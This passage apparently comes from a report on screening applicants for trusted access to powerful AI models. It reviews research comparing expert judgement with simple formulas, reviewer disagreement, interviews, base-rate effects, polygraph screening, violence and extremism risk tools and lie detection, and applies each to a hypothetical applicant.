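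The difference grows when an employer takes only the best candidates. Suppose that half of all applicants would do the job well and the employer hires the top 30 per cent. On the same bell-curve assumption, about 71 of every 100 people hired by formula would do well, compared with 63 chosen by experts and 50 chosen by lot. Kuncel and colleagues estimate a somewhat smaller loss. Across different base rates, they find that relying on expert judgement loses about a quarter of the extra good hires that selection adds.

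The formulas' correlations also depend on how much data was used to set the weights. Weights fitted to one group partly reflect chance features of that group, so they predict less well for the next. The table shows roughly what the formulas could achieve with enough data for stable weights. On a stricter estimate, which applies weights from one sample to another, the formula's correlation for job performance drops to 0.40, and its advantage over experts disappears for advancement and for academic success other than grades. The experts still don't do better than the formula on any of the five outcomes. An access programme with only its first few years of data would be closer to the stricter estimate.

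A more recent review in medicine, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015), gives formulas less credit. It attributes the differences between rules and doctors mostly to different thresholds for calling a patient ill. A developer testing a points table alongside its reviewers would have to check that the table had not merely moved the pass mark, as in the mammography example.

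### The studies that experts won

Grove hoped that the meta-analysis would identify areas where professionals do better than formulas. But the eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common, such as a field or profession. Meehl later understated their share slightly. In the preface to a 1996 edition of his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he put it at "not more than 5 percent", but eight out of 136 is nearly 6 per cent.

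Grove and Meehl suspect that the eight results favouring experts came from chance, helped by the extra information that experts often had. They admit that someone who trusts informal judgement could read the same figures as evidence that it works better in a few settings. The figures don't rule this out, but they are strong evidence against the idea that the two methods are equally good and the results vary only by chance. If that were true, experts should have won about 36 of the 72 studies with a clear winner. Until someone finds a setting where experts win repeatedly, a developer can't know whether its own programme is such a setting.

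Experts clearly outperformed the formula in only one of the hiring and admissions studies, a 1964 study of 38 graduate students. Faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with later success, compared with 0.54 for the formula. But in a 1971 study of another graduate programme, the correlation was 0.19 for the admissions committee and 0.40 for the formula. Both samples were small (the committee's figure is based on 23 students), so neither study provides much evidence about professors in general.

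Experts and formulas tied in half of the studies in Grove's meta-analysis, which is perhaps more encouraging for experts than the eight studies they won. A reviewer who is worse than a formula at weighing the facts both have may make up for it by reading evidence the formula lacks, such as the thank-you note in Petrie's file. Comparing the two is still fair for practical purposes, since real reviewers do see things that a form leaves out. But the programme could also add a line to the table for such evidence.

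### Did the studies test experts at what they are good at?

Robert Holt, a psychologist who disputed Meehl's conclusions for decades, complained that many studies asked clinicians to predict things outside their work, using information they would not have chosen. For example, a counsellor who helps unhappy students isn't an expert on grade averages. In 2004, Westen and Weinberger accepted that formulas often combine information better than clinicians do, but argued that this is little evidence of whether clinicians observe people accurately.

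On this view, the research may understate how well a specialist reviewer can judge applications. Someone who has spent ten years responding to computer break-ins might immediately spot a fake test report in an application, and studies of parole psychiatrists can't rule that out.

The complaint that the experts had too little information is the weaker part of the objection, because in most of Grove's 136 studies they had all the information the formula used and more. Sarbin's counsellors interviewed every student, yet they predicted no better than a formula that used two numbers.

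Unfamiliar tasks can explain some of the results but not the whole pattern. Wittman's psychiatrists were predicting how patients would respond to treatment, which was part of their job. Kuncel and colleagues note that the experts in the hiring studies knew the jobs and the organisations. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, experienced people should also have done much better than beginners. Grove and Meehl report that experience and training made little or no difference to how experts compared with the formula. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, the companion project, combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that experience did improve accuracy, but only by 0.12 standard deviations, or six more correct decisions per hundred. This is about as large as the formula's average advantage, so a very experienced reviewer might be as accurate as a formula that beats the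 average reviewer.

Some experts will say that they are better than the ones in the studies. Grove and Meehl respond by imagining 20 studies of five clinicians each, in which only one or two of the 100 clinicians beat the formula. They argue that anyone who claims to be one of those few should produce a record of past predictions, and they call the claim "professional narcissism" without one. An access programme could apply this idea by having each reviewer write down a probability of misuse for every applicant and later checking those figures against what happened.

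The studies barely test whether experts know what else to ask for before deciding. They mostly compare predictions from a fixed file, and Grove's team excluded some comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict the hard cases while the formula had to predict them all. The exclusion was necessary, because otherwise the clinicians could have raised their score by skipping the difficult people. But a good reviewer of Petrie's application would ask the second client for a signature before accepting or refusing it.

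### Lay people against a commercial score

In 2018 a much-discussed experiment seemed to show that people with no expertise could match a professional instrument. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. A description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants had to predict whether the person would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62 per cent of the time, and COMPAS was right 65 per cent of the time. (Whether COMPAS treats black and white defendants fairly is a separate dispute, which comes later.)

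Dressel and Farid also built a simple formula from only two facts about each defendant, and it was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 137. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* reports that several commentators have cited the experiment as evidence that actuarial instruments are no more accurate than lay people, but those commentators ignore the result for the simple formula. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that a complicated commercial score is worth its price, but it does little to justify giving up formulas.

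The participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, and the descriptions contained only a handful of highly predictive facts. Few judges or reviewers have these advantages. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and then removed them. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 online participants, whom they paid for accuracy.

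They first reproduced the original result. With feedback, participants were right 64 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS and 68 per cent for a standard statistical formula that the researchers fitted themselves. Without feedback, participants' accuracy fell only to 62 per cent. Of these defendants, 48 per cent had gone on to reoffend.

The researchers then asked about arrests for violent crime. Only 11 per cent of the defendants were later arrested for one. COMPAS and the researchers' formula were both right 89 per cent of the time. Participants were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback and only 60 per cent without it. They kept overestimating the risk, even though the researchers repeatedly told them the base rate.

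The 89 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that no defendant would be arrested for violence would also have been right 89 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also measured how well each method ranked people by risk, using records from two other states. Those records included ten further facts about each offender, such as employment and drinking, from a different instrument, the LSI-R. The table shows what percentage of the people who reoffended were in the half that each method rated riskier, compared with the 50 per cent that guessing would find.

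| Method, with all the facts available | State where 9% reoffended | State where 29% reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants, no feedback | 58% | 57% |
| LSI-R | 74% | 62% |
| Formula fitted by the researchers | 80% | 66% |

When participants saw only the five basic facts, they ranked people about as well as the formulas did. The ten extra facts improved the fitted formula's ranking but did little or nothing for the participants'. This matters for holistic review, whose main attraction is that a reviewer can take everything into account, because extra information helps only if the reviewer can use it.

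The participants were not judges or probation officers, and a professional might cope better with a long file or a rare outcome. Experience helped only slightly in the clinical studies, which suggests that the improvement would be modest, though those studies were about mental health. Still, a reviewer at an AI company has a long file, rarely learns how an applicant turned out, and looks for something that very few applicants will do. In Lin's experiments, people did worst compared with formulas in those conditions.

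### The conditions behind these results

Nearly all of these formulas came from settings with many past cases. Burgess had data on 3,000 parolees, and each set of offender records in Lin's experiments covered between 311 and 1,954 people. A few of the hiring and admissions samples had fewer than 40 people, which is one reason the estimates for new samples matter.

The researchers also knew how the cases had turned out, because colleges record grades and courts record arrests. These records leave out prisoners who were denied parole, but they are still far better than anything an access programme has published.

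The people in the next batch were also much like those in the last. Defenders of expert judgement sometimes argue that people, unlike formulas, can adapt when circumstances change. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main dimensions of job performance have stayed stable for decades, and that a formula keeps most of its accuracy unless a good sign becomes a bad one. They know of no such reversal in the hiring literature. But job applicants rarely want the job in order to attack somebody, while some people who apply to use a powerful AI model may want it for that purpose. An attacker who learns that a year-old account earns points can open an account and wait a year before applying.

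Grove and Meehl argue that a clinic can use a formula without having its own data. It can borrow one from a similar clinic or, if none exists, turn the pooled opinions of its experts into a scoring rule, which "will almost certainly do as well as they are doing". The studies by Burgess and Wittman support this, since both used weights that nobody had fitted to data. But in the meta-analysis, unweighted sums did less well than fitted formulas, so a developer's first points table might not have the full average advantage over experts.

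Grove and Meehl recommend checking whether a formula works locally by tallying its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. This is practical in a clinic where many patients relapse. But if only one applicant in a thousand would misuse a model, there is about a three-in-four chance that an access programme's first 300 applicants would include no misusers.

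## Why does a simple formula match or beat an experienced reviewer?

An access programme that has never recorded a case of misuse can't fit a formula to outcomes, but it can fit one to its reviewers' past decisions. Such formulas have usually predicted better than the people they are modelled on, even though they contain nothing those people didn't already know.

### Copying the expert

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had seen 11 personality-test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and had rated every patient from least to most psychotic. About half of the patients had been diagnosed with psychosis and the rest with neurosis. Without using the diagnoses, Goldberg built a model of each psychologist by finding the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He then checked both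 the psychologists and their models against the diagnoses.

Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. The average correlation with the diagnosis rose only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31, but the gain required no new information about the patients. Even when Goldberg built the models from only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, they beat 72 per cent of the psychologists.

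His explanation is that people have off days. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same test results differently on Monday and on Thursday, whereas the model applies the psychologist's usual weights every time. The model also loses something, namely any skill the psychologist has in spotting patterns that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg set the gain against the loss with two equations:

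accuracy of the model = *G* × *R*ₑ

accuracy of the judge = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *R*ₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, *R*ₛ is how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's ratings, and *G* is the correlation between those two sums. *C* measures whether the judge's departures from their own sum pick up anything the best sum misses. The averages were 0.46 for *R*ₑ, 0.77 for *R*ₛ, 0.68 for *G* and 0.08 for *C*. On these figures, the psychologists gained about 0.05 in accuracy by seeing patterns and lost about 0.07 by departing from their own weights.

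So the experts did have some insight that the formula lacked, and in another field that insight might outweigh their inconsistency. Dawes knew of one published case in which it seemed to. Forty-three loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly, and models of their judgements classified 72 per cent correctly. Goldberg later rescaled the ratios, because some had very lopsided distributions, and found that most of the models were then more accurate than the officers they were based on. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly.

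Averaging several people's ratings of the same case also reduces inconsistency. In Goldberg's data, the average of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis, better than the typical model of a single psychologist, but it required 29 people to read every file. A developer with a few dozen high-stakes applications could have three or four people read each one independently, while a developer with thousands might prefer a model of its reviewers. Neither approach would match a formula built from known outcomes, which reached 0.44 on the same patients.

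### Why wrong weights often work

Dawes and his colleague Corrigan tested whether a model of a judge succeeds because it captures the judge's knowledge of how much each fact matters. They replaced the judges' weights with random ones and fixed only the direction in which each fact counted, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They tried 10,000 sets of random weights on each group of cases, and also gave every fact the same weight. The table shows average correlations with the outcome.

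| Outcome predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

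Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights, or better, so the judges' sense of how much each cue mattered added little. Equal weights beat the models of the judges in every row and, more surprisingly, beat weights fitted to real outcomes in three rows out of four.

As in the hiring studies, weights fitted to small samples lost accuracy on new cases. Dawes estimates that an analyst needs 15 or 20 cases for every cue before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. The sample of grades, with 90 students and ten cues, was too small by this standard, but the psychiatric sample, with 861 patients and 11 cues, was easily large enough. To fit weights for a ten-line table, an access programme would need 150 to 200 applicants whose later conduct it knew, and probably far more if nearly all of them behaved well.

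An invented example shows how little the weights can matter. Suppose that a programme rates the conduct of each approved applicant after a year, and wants to predict that rating from three cues: credited vulnerability reports, strength of references and length of clean account history. It first standardises each cue, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, because adding raw numbers of reports to raw numbers of months would be meaningless. Let the cues' correlations with later conduct be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and let each pair of cues have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. For *M* standardised cues, the correlation between their equally weighted sum and the outcome is

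(sum of the cues' correlations with the outcome) / √(*M* + *M*(*M* − 1) × average correlation between cues).

In this case, equal weights give a correlation of 0.6 / √(3 + 6 × 0.2), or 0.29. The best possible weights are far from equal, in the ratio 15 : 8 : 1, but they raise the correlation only to 0.33. On the bell-curve conversion used earlier for hiring, equal weights would place 59 of every 100 applicants in the correct half, above or below average, and the best weights would place 61.

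Petrie might be 1.5 standard deviations above average on credited reports, 0.5 below on references (one of her clients sent only a friendly email) and 1 above on account history. Equal weights would rank her above about 84 per cent of applicants, and the best weights above about 85 per cent. A committee would therefore gain little by spending a month arguing over whether reports deserve twice the points of references.

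Dawes also describes a case in which equal weights settled a political dispute. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and civil-liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides were arguing about particular bullets, but two researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had ballistics experts rate each one for stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. The bullet with the highest score had more stopping power than the one then in use and was less likely to injure, and the city adopted it. OpenAI could divide the work on its four factors for Daybreak in the same way, with executives choosing the factors and security specialists rating the applicants.

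### Does anyone know which way the cues point?

Random weights worked because someone had already judged correctly whether each cue should count for or against an applicant. If a long account history were a slightly bad sign in the example, with a correlation of −0.1 instead of 0.1, the accuracy of the equally weighted sum would fall from 0.29 to 0.20. Leaving that cue out would give an accuracy of 0.32 in either case. A designer who is unsure about a weak cue would therefore lose little accuracy by dropping it.

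The condition is that a higher value on a cue must go with a better outcome whatever the other cues are. This is uncontroversial for college grades as a predictor of graduate grades, but less clear for some of the facts that access programmes collect.

An institution can confirm who an applicant is and dismiss an employee who breaks the rules, so affiliation is plausibly a good sign. But it can also give a dishonest insider cover, and it makes an account more attractive to steal. Whom the institution works for matters too, as Anthropic's October guide noted. Affiliation may therefore count in favour of a cancer laboratory but against a contractor whose final customer is unknown.

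Account history is ambiguous for a different reason. Two years without a violation could mean that the customer is honest, that she hardly used the account, or that the monitoring missed what she did. Neither developer has published the misuse figures that would show whether either cue should count for or against an applicant. A verified identity document is a safer item, since it's hard to think of applicants for whom having one would be a bad sign. Dawes's result therefore strongly supports using simple points for some items in Petrie's table, but only weakly for others.

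Experts are most useful for choosing the cues and their directions. In one study that Dawes cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and then rated the overall severity. All the patients later died, and the overall ratings had almost no relation to how long they lived. A formula that combined the doctors' recorded observations did predict survival, which shows that the doctors had noticed the relevant signs but combined them poorly.

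### Measuring how much reviewers disagree

Goldberg inferred that his psychologists were inconsistent from how their models performed. A more direct method is to give several people the same file and compare their answers. Their errors then have two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Bias is the distance between the reviewers' average answer and the correct one, and noise is the standard deviation of their answers around that average. Suppose an applicant deserves 40 on a suspicion scale of 0 to 100, and reviewers give her 46 on average with a standard deviation of 10. Their mean squared error is the squared bias plus the squared noise, or 36 + 100 = 136. A formula that always gives her 51 is off by 11 points, nearly twice the reviewers' bias, but its squared error is only 121. It beats a reviewer picked at random because it has no noise. The average of four independent reviewers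 would beat the formula, since averaging divides the squared noise by four and reduces the total to 61.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, measured disagreement in 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. Only 18 to 29 per cent of the variation in single reviewers' scores reflected differences between the applications. To reach the 75 per cent that researchers usually call good, a funder would need to average the scores from 8 to 14 reviews of each application.

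Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* distinguishes three kinds of noise. Some reviewers are stricter than others with everybody (level noise). Reviewers also differ in what they are strict about, so one may distrust freelancers and another foreign firms (pattern noise). And the same reviewer may judge the same file differently on another day (occasion noise). Correcting for strict and lenient reviewers would have reduced disagreement in the Norwegian data by only about 1.5 per cent. Most of the disagreement came from ambiguous applications and from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications.

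Specialist knowledge didn't increase agreement either. Reviewers whom the funders picked for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15 per cent more than general panel members. The specialists may have noticed more points that experts legitimately dispute, or received harder applications. An AI developer that hires veteran penetration testers as reviewers may get better judgements, but probably not closer agreement between them.

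American grant reviewers did even worse in an experiment that copied the procedure of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, compared 43 reviewers' ratings and written critiques of 25 applications, and concluded that an application's fate seemed to depend more on who read it than on what it proposed. According to Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score. A points table would remove this disagreement because it fixes how many points to deduct for each weakness. People could still disagree about whether something is a weakness at all, such as whether an email counts as authorisation.

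Discussion can make the problem harder to see. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides by two members of the same team, reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Individual reviewers scored 0.08. After panels discussed the applications, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Each panel had reached a different consensus. An access team that always ends its meetings in agreement could have the same problem without knowing it.

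The NIH experiment probably exaggerates the disagreement. As Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains, all the applications had eventually won funding, some after revision, so reviewers had to separate the good from the excellent. The Norwegian data came from ordinary competitions, and agreement there was higher, though still poor. Reviewers can find it easier to agree on bad applications. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund in 81 to 82 per cent of cases when it was poor, but in only 33 to 35 per cent when it was among the best. If access reviewers are similar, they will mostly agree about hopeless applications and disagree about people like Petrie.

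Expert reviewers sometimes agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among reviewers of European research grants, even before they had discussed the proposals. Because agreement varies, a developer has to measure how much its own reviewers disagree, which is much easier than measuring their accuracy. It could give every reviewer the same 25 old files, forbid them to confer, and compare the decisions. It wouldn't need to know whether any of the applicants had misused a model.

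### When an interview makes prediction worse

A reviewer who is unsure about Petrie will naturally want to talk to her. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) tested most people's assumption that a conversation can only help, or at worst do nothing. They had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University interview other students for 20 minutes and then predict their grades for a term. The researchers also gave the interviewers each interviewee's earlier grade average and told them it was the best single predictor. Most of the interviewers made a second prediction about a student they hadn't met, from the written facts alone.

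The predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with the real grades after an interview and 0.61 without one. Repeating the earlier grade average would have given 0.65. The researchers attribute the weaker predictions after interviews to dilution, meaning that an interviewer picks up so many irrelevant impressions that she gives less weight to the one fact that matters, the earlier average.

In some of the interviews, the interviewee gave random answers after a break halfway through, saying yes or no according to the first letters of the last two words of each question. None of these interviews broke down, and the interviewers who received random answers were as likely as the others to feel they had learned a lot about the person. In a later experiment, students watched recordings and had to say whether the answers were random. Of the 32 who had watched a random interview, 19 thought it was genuine.

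The evidence that interviews reduce accuracy is weaker than the evidence that they create misplaced confidence. Students who only watched an interview predicted about as badly with it (0.28) as without it (0.26). The interviewers in the first experiment were amateurs, and they were predicting only seven different grade averages. But Dana and colleagues also cite a case involving real admissions staff. In 1979 a Texas medical school had to admit 50 applicants whom it had rejected largely because of their interviews. By the end of their training and a year of practice, these 50 had done as well as the students the school originally chose.

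Interviews in which every applicant gets the same questions predict job performance somewhat better than free conversation. If a programme adds the interviewer's rating to its points table, the designers set how much that rating counts. Without a points table, a reviewer who has just had a pleasant half-hour with Petrie can give that impression any amount of weight.

### Consistent mistakes

Petrie's table gives 25 points to applicants with an employer or institution to vouch for them. If freelancers are just as trustworthy as employees, they score 25 points lower for no good reason. Noisy reviewers would treat some freelancers unfairly and let others through, but the table makes the same mistake with every freelancer. In the error formula, the table reduces the noise to zero but leaves the bias unchanged.

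A formula based on experts' decisions can also reproduce their mistakes. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of their decisions will also give it the wrong weight. If all of a developer's reviewers give too much weight to university email addresses, a model of their decisions will too, and so will the average of their judgements.

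Changing one number in the table would correct the mistake for every later applicant, which is far easier than retraining a team of reviewers. But someone has to discover the mistake first, and if a programme turns away nearly all freelancers, its staff will have few cases from which to learn that those freelancers were harmless.

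## Can any screen pick out the rare malicious applicant?

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a trusted access programme and ten of them intend to misuse the model. The programme's screen flags 80 per cent of malicious applicants and 5 per cent of legitimate ones, and the programme refuses everyone the screen flags.

| | Flagged: no access | Passed: access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would misuse the model** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
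| **Legitimate** | 500 | 9,490 | 9,990 |
| **Total** | 508 | 9,492 | 10,000 |

The programme keeps out eight attackers and lets in two. It also turns away 500 people who mean no harm, so fewer than 2 per cent of the people it refuses are malicious. A colleague who knew only that this screen had flagged Petrie should still think she is very probably honest.

### What rarity does to a good screen

The share of flagged applicants who are malicious, or positive predictive value, depends on three numbers:

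positive predictive value = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)),

where *s* is the sensitivity (0.8 in the example), *f* the false-refusal rate (0.05) and *b* the base rate (0.001). With 999 legitimate applicants for every malicious one, a small error rate among the legitimate produces far more flags than a high detection rate among the malicious. The next table keeps the same screen and changes only the base rate.

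| Malicious applicants per 10,000 | Attackers flagged | Legitimate people flagged | Malicious share of those flagged | Attackers admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 500 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 2 |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% | 200 |

Nobody outside the developers knows which row is closest to a real programme, and the developers may not know either. A model that helps with hacking probably attracts more attackers than ordinary software does, but requiring a passport and a selfie probably puts some of them off.

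If attackers are rare, a programme's overall refusal rate is nearly the same as its refusal rate for legitimate applicants (5.1 and 5.0 per cent in the original example). A developer that published its overall refusal rate would therefore give outsiders a fair estimate of its false-refusal rate.

Overall accuracy is as poor a guide here as it was for violent arrests. The screen classifies about 95 per cent of applicants correctly, but admitting everybody would be correct for about 99.9 per cent. The screen is still useful because it keeps out eight attackers. It turns away about 62 legitimate people for each of them, which may be justified if an attacker could do enough damage.

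On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, this screen already has an AUC of 0.96. For half of the flagged applicants to be malicious, a screen that still caught 80 per cent of attackers would need an AUC of about 0.998, because it could wrongly flag only 8 in 10,000 legitimate applicants. The instruments for predicting violence in an earlier section had AUCs of about 0.7. A screen with that AUC would have to flag 54 per cent of legitimate applicants to catch the same eight attackers.

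Checking the flagged applicants a second time is more promising, because the malicious share among those 508 people is already 16 times what it was among all applicants. If the second check is as good as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, refusing only the people who fail both would turn away about 25 legitimate applicants instead of 500, and one in five of the people refused would be malicious. However, between three and four attackers would get in, instead of two. These estimates also wouldn't hold if both checks relied on the same forged letter, because they would then tend to make the same mistake.

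### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council, in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), used almost the same numbers to advise the US Department of Energy on whether to screen its laboratory staff with polygraphs, which record heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The council, which advises the American government on science, imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and gave the test an "accuracy index" (another name for the AUC) of 0.90.

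If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they make the test much harder to fail, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. At either setting, spies make up at most about 5 per cent of those who fail.

Those figures overstate the polygraph's accuracy. The National Research Council found a median index of 0.86 in laboratory studies and expected it to be lower in screening. At 0.86, on the bell-curve assumption, catching eight spies would mean failing about 2,460 loyal employees. Most of the studies used mock crimes, in which a volunteer lies about one recent and definite event. In screening, an employee asked whether she has "ever" revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may not know whether her answer is true.

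The council concluded that the test was not accurate enough for the department to rely on. It noted that doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but usually when they have a more accurate test for patients who screen positive. The polygraph had no such follow-up, so the council advised that a failed test should at most start a detailed investigation, and that no one should lose a job over a failed test alone. The same advice suits a low access score. Petrie's 45 points justify asking her second client for a signature, but they are weak grounds for any conclusion about her character.

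The department later cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people produces fewer false alarms, but it raises the share of spies among those who fail only if spies are more common in the posts still tested.

The council did see some use in the polygraph as a deterrent, even if the test doesn't work, because people who believe in it may confess or never apply. But it also warned that officials who believe in the test may relax their other precautions. Access programmes carry a similar risk, since approval itself reduces the model's refusals. The two attackers who pass the screen in the example would therefore face weaker safeguards than a member of the public.

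### Instruments for commoner harms

Psychologists have had more success predicting violence among prisoners and psychiatric patients, where the base rate is hundreds of times higher. Their two best-known instruments work quite differently.

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) is an actuarial tool. Its developers followed 618 men who had been through a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario. Just under a third committed another violent offence. The developers kept 12 items that predicted violent reoffending, including age at the time of the offence, history of alcohol problems and a rating of psychopathy. Each item is weighted by how far the reoffending rate among the men who had it differed from the average. The total score places a person in one of nine groups, each with its own observed rate of violence.

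A diagnosis of schizophrenia lowers the VRAG score, because the men in the sample who had one reoffended less than the others, most of whom had different problems. Experts assigning points by judgement could easily have made the diagnosis raise the score instead. The developers could correct their intuitions because they had data on about 190 violent reoffenders. If one approved applicant in 1,000 misuses a model, an access programme would have to approve about 190,000 applicants to have as many cases.

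The HCR-20, the earlier example of structured professional judgement, takes its name from its three groups of factors. Ten are historical, such as previous violence. Five are clinical and concern the person's present state, such as insight into their condition. The last five concern risk management, such as whether the person will have support and a workable plan after release. The assessor then judges the risk to be low, moderate or high. Most of the VRAG's items never change, whereas an HCR-20 assessment can take into account that a man has stopped drinking and found somewhere to live.

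Neither approach is clearly more accurate. The nine violence tools mentioned earlier included both kinds, and their AUCs were so close that the differences could easily come from the samples. This is mildly encouraging for an access programme, which could adopt a structured list now without waiting for the outcome data that an actuarial instrument needs. But the HCR-20's factors came from decades of research on violent people, and no comparable research exists on people who misuse AI models.

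*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) examined how well such tools work in practice by pooling 73 samples with nearly 25,000 people from 13 countries. It included only replication studies, which test a tool on new people. Almost 24 per cent of the participants offended during an average follow-up of about four years.

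Among people whom tools that predict violence rated as higher-risk, a median of 41 per cent went on to commit a violent offence, with a range of 27 to 60 per cent in the middle half of the samples. The figure was 23 per cent for tools that predict sexual offences and 52 per cent for tools that predict any offence, according to the National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*. The authorities would have to detain two people whom a tool rated as risky to prevent one from being violent. They could release ten people whom it rated as low-risk before one of them was violent.

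Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tools are good at identifying low-risk people, but that the evidence doesn't support using them as the sole basis for detention, sentencing or release. The base rate partly explains the tools' success with low-risk people, because most people in these samples would not have offended anyway. Similarly, if a programme admitted all 10,000 applicants in the opening example, 99.9 per cent of its users would be harmless.

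The chance that a person flagged by such a tool will offend depends heavily on the base rate. When a quarter of a group will offend and 41 per cent of those flagged do, a flag roughly doubles a person's odds of offending. For an applicant who starts at one in 1,000, the same doubling gives about two in 1,000. Evidence strong enough to justify close supervision of a released prisoner would therefore hardly be grounds for a second look at Petrie.

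The evidence for these tools is also weaker than their wide use suggests. A decade after that review, *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) still described uncertainty about how much good evidence supported tools that forensic hospitals use routinely.

### Extremists and lone attackers

Terrorism is closer than ordinary violence to the misuse an access programme is meant to prevent, because it is rare, deliberate and sometimes carefully planned. Psychologists have built instruments for assessing it too. VERA-2R, which assessors use mainly with people already convicted or suspected of extremist offences, lists indicators of belief, social contacts, capability and motivation, along with signs that someone is moving away from violence. TRAP-18 is meant for people who may attack alone. It lists eight warning behaviours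 that tend to come shortly before an attack, such as telling a third party about the plan, and ten longer-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance mixed with moral outrage. Both instruments help assessors organise their judgement but don't produce a probability of violence.

Researchers have mostly tested these tools on past cases of known extremists and attackers. Such studies can show whether two assessors give the same ratings and how many attackers showed each sign. Without a suitable comparison group, they can't show how many people have the same signs and never hurt anyone. If 80 per cent of lone attackers had an obsessive grievance and 5 per cent of everybody else did too, the results would match those in the opening table. A forward-looking test would have to assess many thousands of people and wait for a handful to attack, and the police could not reasonably be expected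 to hold back during it.

VERA-2R and TRAP-18 are useful models for organising an investigation of someone who has already caused concern. They have not been shown to work for screening a large pool of mostly harmless strangers, such as the applicants to an access programme.

### Can a reviewer spot a liar?

Low base rates are as much a problem for human reviewers as for a points table. To match the screen in the opening example, reviewers would have to flag 80 per cent of malicious applicants and only 5 per cent of legitimate ones. Advocates of interviews may believe that an experienced person can sense when somebody is lying, and psychologists have tested that belief many times.

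*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 studies in which 24,483 people without special training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of true statements.

Police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and other professionals did no better. In 20 comparisons between experts and others judging the same statements, the difference was close to zero. A later analysis by the same researchers, described in Science News' *Lie defectives*, found no good evidence that a few individuals are gifted. The best individual scores reached about 75 per cent, no higher than luck alone would produce among so many people.

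If reviewers judged the 10,000 applicants at the rates in the 2006 study, they would suspect about five of the ten attackers and 3,900 legitimate people. About 0.12 per cent of the suspects would be malicious, barely more than the 0.1 per cent in the whole pool. Real reviewers would not suspect 39 per cent of applicants, but if they suspected only 5 per cent of the honest ones, with the same weak ability to detect lies, they would catch fewer than one of the ten attackers.

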